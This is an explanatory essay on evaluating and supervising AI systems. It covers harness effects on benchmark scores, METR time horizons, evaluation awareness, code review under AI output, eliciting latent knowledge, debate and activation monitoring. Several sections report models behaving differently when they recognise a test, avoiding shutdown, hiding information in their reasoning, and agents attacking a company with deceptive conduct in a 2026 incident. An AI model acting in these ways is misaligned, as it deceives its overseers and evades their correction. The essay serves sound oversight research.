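Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds. One is auxiliary oversight, in which researchers overlook a feature of a test that stopped a model from showing what it can do. The other is mechanistic chauvinism, in which they dismiss a model's successful method because people don't use it.

A model's results on a grammar test can depend on how it is tested. Researchers can show the model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produces better results. Asking the model which is better also tests whether it can make explicit judgements about grammar, which is a separate skill.

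Comparisons with people can be unfair in the same way. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Huginn, the experimental looped model, had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. With only a few loops it preferred "jars", but with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

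An evaluator would commit mechanistic chauvinism by marking down Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition because the model estimates the size of the answer instead of carrying the 1. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, the ones they know, but object to requiring that a model exercise those abilities the way humans do.

A model's defender could use auxiliary factors to excuse any failure. The excuse is convincing only if removing the supposed obstacle restores the model's performance, as it did with the nested sentences. Whether the excuse matters also depends on the purpose of the test. A company that will always use a model under the same awkward conditions needs to know how the model performs under those conditions. But if the test is for a dangerous ability, a low score with an obstacle in place offers little reassurance, because somebody may later remove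 the obstacle.

Overlooking people's own mistakes can also distort the comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes anthropofabulation, the bias of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Someone with this bias might expect near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's errors as slips.

### Lessons from animal research

Scientists who study animals have made both kinds of mistake. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to add, subtract and tell the time by tapping his hoof. An investigation found that he was reading the faces and body language of the people who asked the questions, as the magazine Asterisk recounts in an essay on animals and AI.

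Partly to prevent such errors, behaviourists used only simple, tightly controlled experiments, many of them with rats pressing levers. Their results were reliable, but their methods could hardly have revealed more complicated abilities. Other tests failed because they suited people better than the animals. Gibbons ignored tools that researchers had put on the ground, apparently because their hands are adapted to swinging through trees and are bad at picking things up. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them. Elephants at first failed the mirror test for self-recognition because the mirrors were too small.

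The essay compares the hanging tools to prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, because both fit the task to the subject's abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* relates anthropocentric bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the refusal to see human-like abilities in animals that have them.

Language models may be even more prone to the Clever Hans problem than animals, because developers train them to pick up on what users want. A researcher's expectations can influence the wording of a prompt, and the model may respond to those expectations. But researchers have ways to catch this error that nobody had with the horse, such as running the same model again with different wording or looking at its activations.

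### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and goals. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game and determines what the model can remember.

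Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. ARC Prize ran both with six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
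| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the game's history.

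OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

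Neither harness measures the model alone. The Standard harness measures how well a model learns a game when it has to decide what to write down. It is better for comparing models, because every company's model faces the same conditions. The adapter measures the combination of a model and its maker's memory system, which is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. It also seems fairer for comparisons with people, because the human players didn't forget their thoughts after every move.

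Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it did this too. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The human baseline is also easy to misread. The score measures how efficiently a player uses actions relative to that baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it, so players who gave up didn't affect the baseline. It reports that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. By that estimate, a score of 99.9% is far above the average tester's.

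With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after learning to solve the games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals that most real work lacks. The adapter also creates a problem for outside testers such as ARC Prize, because they can't read the reasoning it preserves, though OpenAI presumably can.

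### Human time as a scale

Time horizons, like the one estimated for Astra without written reasoning, compare machines with people by how long a task takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes them for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and average the times of those who succeed. They then fit a curve to predict how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

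horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the horizon for a success rate of 50%, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 30 minutes. If β is 0.5, the task length for an 80% chance of success falls to 7.5 minutes.

The curve describes an average, and tasks of the same length can vary widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If human time measured difficulty for GPT-5 well, the model would have succeeded about half the time on most of these tasks, so something other than length must separate the two groups.

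Part of the reason may be that people spend time on things that take a model very little effort. A programmer might spend an hour looking up unfamiliar commands or an hour on a single difficult idea. METR says agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they look up less and often write code in one attempt.

Time horizons also differ between subjects. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. The estimates are also imprecise. At the time, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

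The length assigned to a task also depends on how the human baseline is measured. METR uses the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, and the ordinary mean would give lengths about 25% longer on average. The professionals also start without the background knowledge of someone already in the job, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

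Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and warns that people read too much into even the 80% horizons. METR accepts many of these limits but stands by the long-term trend, since errors of this size matter less when horizons grow by several orders of magnitude. This seems reasonable for tidy software tasks like METR's, but the trend doesn't help much in deciding whether to give a model a particular two-hour job.

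### Harms that nobody listed

Safety tests have a different problem, because they start with a list of behaviours to look for. Researchers think of a harm, such as deception or seeking power, then design situations that might produce it. Pierucci and colleagues worry about "construct completeness", or whether the list includes every property of the model that matters. A model could pass every test and still have a harmful tendency that nobody thought to test for.

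For example, a model that prepares financial reports might check its figures carefully when they feed into another calculation but not when they go straight to a reader. Tests for honesty, flattery and sabotage could all miss this habit. Anyone who noticed it could easily describe it and add a test. Pierucci and colleagues are also concerned about a harder case, in which the distinction behind a model's behaviour matches no human concept.

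If a test shows that a model avoids being switched off, researchers might call this self-preservation. That familiar label could describe the behaviour well without describing the distinction the model acts on, so it might be a poor guide to what the model does in other situations.

Nobody has demonstrated a harm of the harder kind, and Pierucci and colleagues still consider the familiar categories indispensable. Supervisors can also look for bad results, such as missing money or an incorrect report, without knowing the cause or having a name for the model's habit. This works less well when the damage appears slowly or the supervisors can't judge the result themselves.

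### When a model recognises a test

A test is useful only if a model behaves in it roughly as it would in ordinary use. Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Recognising a test, saying so and behaving differently because of it are separate things, and measuring one reveals little about the others.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests by asking them to classify 746 records as tests or real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The wording of the question changed scores by up to 0.08. The source of the records also mattered, because every model tended to judge conversations involving Claude as more like real use.

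Models may also recognise the format of a test instead of its purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether 37 open models could recognise tests, and 24 did better than chance. One Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 when the format of the prompts no longer revealed their purpose, so it had apparently learned what benchmark questions look like.

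A model can represent the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones without mentioning it in its responses. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes that separated the two kinds of prompt in all six models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of recognising a test. The correlation between the probe's reading and what the model wrote was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for a random direction.

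The result also depends on which text researchers read. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness of a test in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning but in only 2.6% of the summaries of that reasoning.

The evidence is mixed on whether models act on this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research from the same year in which stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. But Pierucci and colleagues cite tests for covert rule-breaking in which models broke fewer rules when they reasoned explicitly about being tested. A model's stated beliefs can also fail to match its behaviour in other ways, as happened with Mythos 5.

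The most direct measure is the difference in behaviour between two versions of a test. Nayan and colleagues define the gap as

gap = |S₁ − S₂|

where S₁ and S₂ are the same safety score under two descriptions of the situation. They gave 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied 18.0% of the time. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. So the models were more careful when they had reason to expect a grader, but they were at least as careful when they had reason to think that the consequences were real. A simple rule that models behave better in tests would not predict this.

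Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Frequent remarks of this kind are a good reason for caution, but a model that rarely makes them may still recognise a test, and may behave differently outside it.

### Designing better tests

Evaluators can learn more by running a test under different conditions and reporting all the results, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. The highest score is the safest guide to a dangerous ability, because it comes closest to what the model could do with the right support. If the model is being tested for a job that depends on reliability, the lowest score under realistic conditions is more informative.

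Tests of reliability also need plenty of easy tasks, since a capable model may unexpectedly fail at them. METR estimates that measuring success at the 99% level would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. Even a model that passed 300 random tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%. Very few of the tasks can be broken, because if 2% were, even a perfect model would score below 99%.

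Comparisons between people and models are more useful when both get the same instructions, examples, memory and tools. Exact matching is sometimes impossible, since a person can't have a model's memory, but evaluators can report the differences. The human baseline should also include people who failed the task, because counting only those who succeeded overstates human performance.

The most precise tests come from knowing how a model works. Researchers studied how CodeLlama-13B tagged removed objects and predicted failures that few people would otherwise have thought to test for. Millière and Rathkopf argue that looking inside a model is also the most direct way to find out whether something in the test caused a failure. For most of the work that companies want models to do, nobody knows the mechanism well enough to predict where a model will fail, so evaluators have to rely on large, varied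 samples.

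## Supervising systems that outpace their reviewers

Large, varied samples of a model's work are useful only if somebody can judge whether the work is right. Sometimes there is too much of it to review. An accountant who receives 10,000 expense claims on Friday afternoon could understand any of them but can't read them all by Monday. At other times the reviewer has enough time but lacks the necessary concepts. The same accountant could spend all weekend on one page about protein folding and still not know whether it was correct.

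Hiring more reviewers helps when there is too much AI output to check, but not when the output is too hard for any of them to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

### How much a person can read

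Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents around the clock, and each writes 10,000 words of reasoning, messages and code an hour. A careful reviewer reads 200 words a minute, or 12,000 an hour, for six hours a day. To read everything, the company would need

reviewers = (100 × 10,000 × 24) / (12,000 × 6) ≈ 333

These figures are assumptions, and code usually takes longer to read than prose. Even if the reviewers read twice as fast, the company would still need 167 of them, more than one for each agent.

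The company could instead read a random sample. The agents work a total of 2,400 hours a day, and three or four reviewers could read 24 of those hours. If a fault appears in 5% of the hours, the chance of seeing it on a given day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, so the reviewers would almost certainly find it within a week. But if an agent does something harmful in just one hour, the chance that they read that hour is only 1%. Sampling therefore finds common faults but usually misses the rare, odd mistakes that make AI systems hard to predict.

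### What doubling output did to code review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

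| Measure | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total output grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing it grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Reviewers approved most of the extra work without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

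The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-written, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. AI-written changes also merged about as often as others, although this is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient.

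The revert rate is better evidence, but it counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. If people read less code, they may also notice fewer faults. A stable revert rate could mean that the AI reviewers were good, that the code was good, or that problems were accumulating unnoticed. He and colleagues say their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain.

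Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. The company was unusual in giving its developers unlimited AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. In *On Autopilot* (2026), most of the pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review. That study calculates a rate for each project so that the largest don't dominate. Projects that did skip review seemed to choose by risk, skipping it for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. Agents' changes also merged faster than people's,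 the opposite of what happened at the software company.

Reviewers who lack the time to read code can gradually lose the ability to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. An engineer who spends a year approving code she hasn't read may no longer be able to review it properly when she has time.

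### Fifty years of reading

Reconstructing what a group of agents did can be harder than reviewing their finished work, because investigators don't know in advance which parts of the record matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

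If the average transcript had one million tokens, at about three-quarters of a word per token, the set contained nearly a billion words. The careful reviewer described above, working 250 days a year, would need 54 years to read it, while the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

AI agents did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages about the transcripts. A person could read those pages in a week or two, but checking them was difficult. A short extract from a transcript often made little sense without the surrounding text, and the agents wrote reports that were hard to follow and in which the most important findings were often not highlighted.

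Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look harmless. METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

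### The diamond in the vault

More time would not help if no reviewer could recognise the important facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many defences. For each possible plan, a network called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera would show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good.

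Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The video would look perfect, so people would approve the plan. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor would almost certainly have to represent the swap somewhere in its activations. Information that the system has but its supervisors can't observe is called latent knowledge.

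The obvious solution is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's activations. The developers hope to get a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms. But they might get a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | "Is the diamond there?" Direct translator | "Is the diamond there?" Human simulator |
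|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Developers can label the first two cases correctly, but they can't label the third if they don't know about the fake. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores in training. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and are fooled in 20 of them, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,980.

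Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would separate the two. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera so that the video fools other viewers, then label it truthfully. Training on such examples would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could pass by imitating an ideal viewer who checks for every trick that people know, and it would still miss a trick that relied on undiscovered physics.

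AI assistants could first teach people the missing physics, but this might take too much computing power. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The predictor in the vault could therefore continue to use physics that the assistants can't explain with the computing power available.

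### When there is no diamond in the model

The vault example also illustrates ontology mismatch, in which a model and its overseers divide the world into different categories. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The predictor might store what occupies each point in space. This mismatch is easy to overcome, because a reporter can find the points that contain the diamond and check whether they are inside the vault.

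A better predictor might have nothing that corresponds so neatly to a diamond or a thief. People could know every number in it and still not know how to calculate the answer to their question. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our own universe. We might eventually recognise ourselves in the simulation, and the right translation could then seem obvious, but they want a method that finds it for any predictor.

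One idea for avoiding the human simulator was to reward answers that depend more on the predictor's activations. The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while a translator's answer also depends on whether the diamond is real. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the activations as a source of randomness. It randomly picks one of the stories that would fit the video, so its answers vary as much as the developers want without being more truthful.

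Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes looking for cases where the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for an unusual reason. Supervisors would only have to notice that the reason differed from the normal one, without translating it. But harmless new events also have unusual causes, so somebody would still have to decide which alarms were serious.

### Why good feedback may not be enough

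Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether a piece of code is correct. An honest system gives the answer that it considers most probable:

honest answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the system observes), according to the system's own beliefs

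An evaluator can reward only the answer that looks most probable to the evaluator:

rewarded answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

Suppose a system is 95% sure that a program contains a subtle bug, but an engineer who can't see the bug is 90% sure that the program is correct. The system's honest answer would be "faulty", but the engineer would reward it for answering "correct". On simple programs the engineer is always right, so the honest answer is also the one rewarded.

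If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator. The second result matters more because it applies even when developers label all the training data correctly.

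The theorem covers only training methods that have no preference between equally capable systems, so it does not show that training will usually go wrong. Methods that use activations to favour honest systems could still work. Reporting what it represents might also be simpler for a network than simulating a person. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables. This sets aside ontology mismatch, which could make the real problem considerably harder.

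### Looking for the answer in the activations

Experiments on existing models suggest that activations often contain correct answers that the output does not give. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues that searches for such answers without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a probe gives a statement the probability p⁺ and its negation p⁻, training minimises

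(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises low confidence. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

This doesn't solve the problem of the vault, because negating a statement changes more than its truth. A person who believes the diamond is there also disbelieves that it is missing. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by finding the model's representation of what people believe.

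Later experiments by Mallen and colleagues, cited by Friedl and colleagues, tested probes on "quirky" models trained to make systematic errors whenever a prompt mentioned a person called Bob. The probes could usually still read the right answer from the activations, although they did less well on questions harder than those they were trained on. The experiments show that a model can represent a familiar fact and output something else. Because the researchers created the errors and knew all the right answers, the experiments don't test facts that people can't check or have no concept for.

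*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality and then asking it to answer as an ideal evaluator would. This could encourage the model to use knowledge that a weak evaluator would not reward. But nobody can provide examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might learn to imitate an evaluator only slightly better than the best one in its training data.

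### Settling a dispute with one invoice

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they can't fully check unaided. For example, an AI system might claim that 1,024 invoices total £50,000 when nobody has time to add them up. Many scalable oversight methods divide a large judgement into small ones.

With task decomposition, the company splits the invoices into 32 batches of 32. One AI assistant adds up each batch, and another adds the 32 subtotals. A person can check any one of these 33 sums in a few minutes but has to check all of them to be certain of the total.

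Debate can require much less checking. A second AI system disputes the first system's total of £50,000 for 1,024 invoices, and the first has to give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, so the second system picks that half. The first system then divides those 512 invoices in the same way, and the process repeats. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single invoice. If the original total was wrong, the first system's figure for that invoice will be wrong too, and the judge can check it by reading the invoice.

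Debate works here because a total is the sum of its parts, an honest opponent can find the part that is wrong, and a person can check an invoice. In many arguments, the error is harder to find. A false argument might have 1,000 steps that each look 99.9% certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 37%, but an honest opponent may be unable to say which one is wrong.

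In a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the faulty one. They prove that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

Bodkin and colleagues write that experimental progress has been limited to certain scenarios, and they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. They cite 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This is discouraging for cases in which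 a reviewer can see everything but lacks the concepts to understand it.

### Judgements that don't come apart

An experienced doctor may recognise an illness from a patient's general appearance without being able to list the signs. Suppose there are 50 signs, and each multiplies the odds of the illness by 1.1. A judge who examined any one of them would rightly call it weak evidence. Together, if they are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

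A debate could handle this case if the doctor could name the signs and the judge could check each one. Debate becomes much harder if the signs matter only in combination, or if nobody has words for them. Similarly, the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves could get better at finding such moves without anyone explaining the ideas behind them. Someone judging a debate about one of those moves would need more than a list of reasons.

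Supervisors can sometimes test a holistic judgement by its results. They can check a doctor's diagnoses against later laboratory tests, or an AI system's chess moves against the outcome of the game. This requires results that arrive soon enough and that people can interpret, which the vault lacks. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if debate and decomposition worked as intended, they would not guarantee a truthful reporter, because the predictor could still have learned things that its assistants lacked the resources to explain.

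### What each design costs

Companies can also make the systems themselves easier to supervise. The main options fail in different ways:

| Design | Main cost | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning in text | Gives up designs that could compute more between words | Steps within one forward pass, and written ideas that readers can't follow |
| Report opaque serial depth before training | Companies reveal something about their designs | What a model has learned to do within that depth |
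| Monitor activations | Needs access to the model, labelled examples and repeated testing | Distinctions that nobody knows to look for |
| Have AI systems write summaries | Computing power, and errors that are hard to catch | Whatever the summarising system misses or misunderstands |

Keeping reasoning in text gives supervisors more to read. The reasoning would probably make up much of the 24 million words a day that the company's 100 agents produce, so the company would still need a way to choose which parts people read.

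Reporting opaque serial depth (the length of the longest chain of computation between readable points) doesn't add to the amount anyone has to read. Sheffield and colleagues favour it partly because nobody agrees on how to measure monitorability directly. But they note that the figure could mislead if a developer trained a low-depth model to imitate the outputs of a much deeper one. The new model's depth would stay low, but it might inherit skills that it would not have learned alone, such as hiding information in its reasoning. They want companies to disclose this kind of training.

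Activation monitors can run on every token, so they are the best fit when reviewers are short of time. But even a very accurate monitor can create a lot of work. The company's agents write about 32 million tokens a day, so one false alarm per 100,000 tokens would mean 320 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly nine reviewers' time.

Monitors trained on human labels can also miss concepts that nobody has named. Natural language autoencoders can miss them too, because they have to put everything into English. Pachocki hopes to combine activation monitors with written reasoning. This would help when one reveals information that the other lacks, but it would help less when a concept appears in neither the text nor the monitor's labels.

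AI summaries save the most time, but readers have to trust the system that wrote them. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits in its investigation and still had to accept many conclusions it couldn't check. It also couldn't rule out that its analysis agents had misled it, since they ran on a model that had taken part in the incident. A company could have two unrelated models summarise the same records and send people the passages on which the models disagree. This would catch mistakes that only one model makes, but not a blind spot that both learned from similar training data.

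Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the reviewers as well as the systems. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors choose an important piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. The people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must pause that work until they can. Auditing only a sample of the work keeps the process manageable, and people who expect an audit have a reason to understand what they approve.

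The audit would require a deep understanding of the design and of how the work was done, and good familiarity with the results. It would not require anyone to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. This standard is realistic, but a team could meet it without knowing which concepts its model uses.
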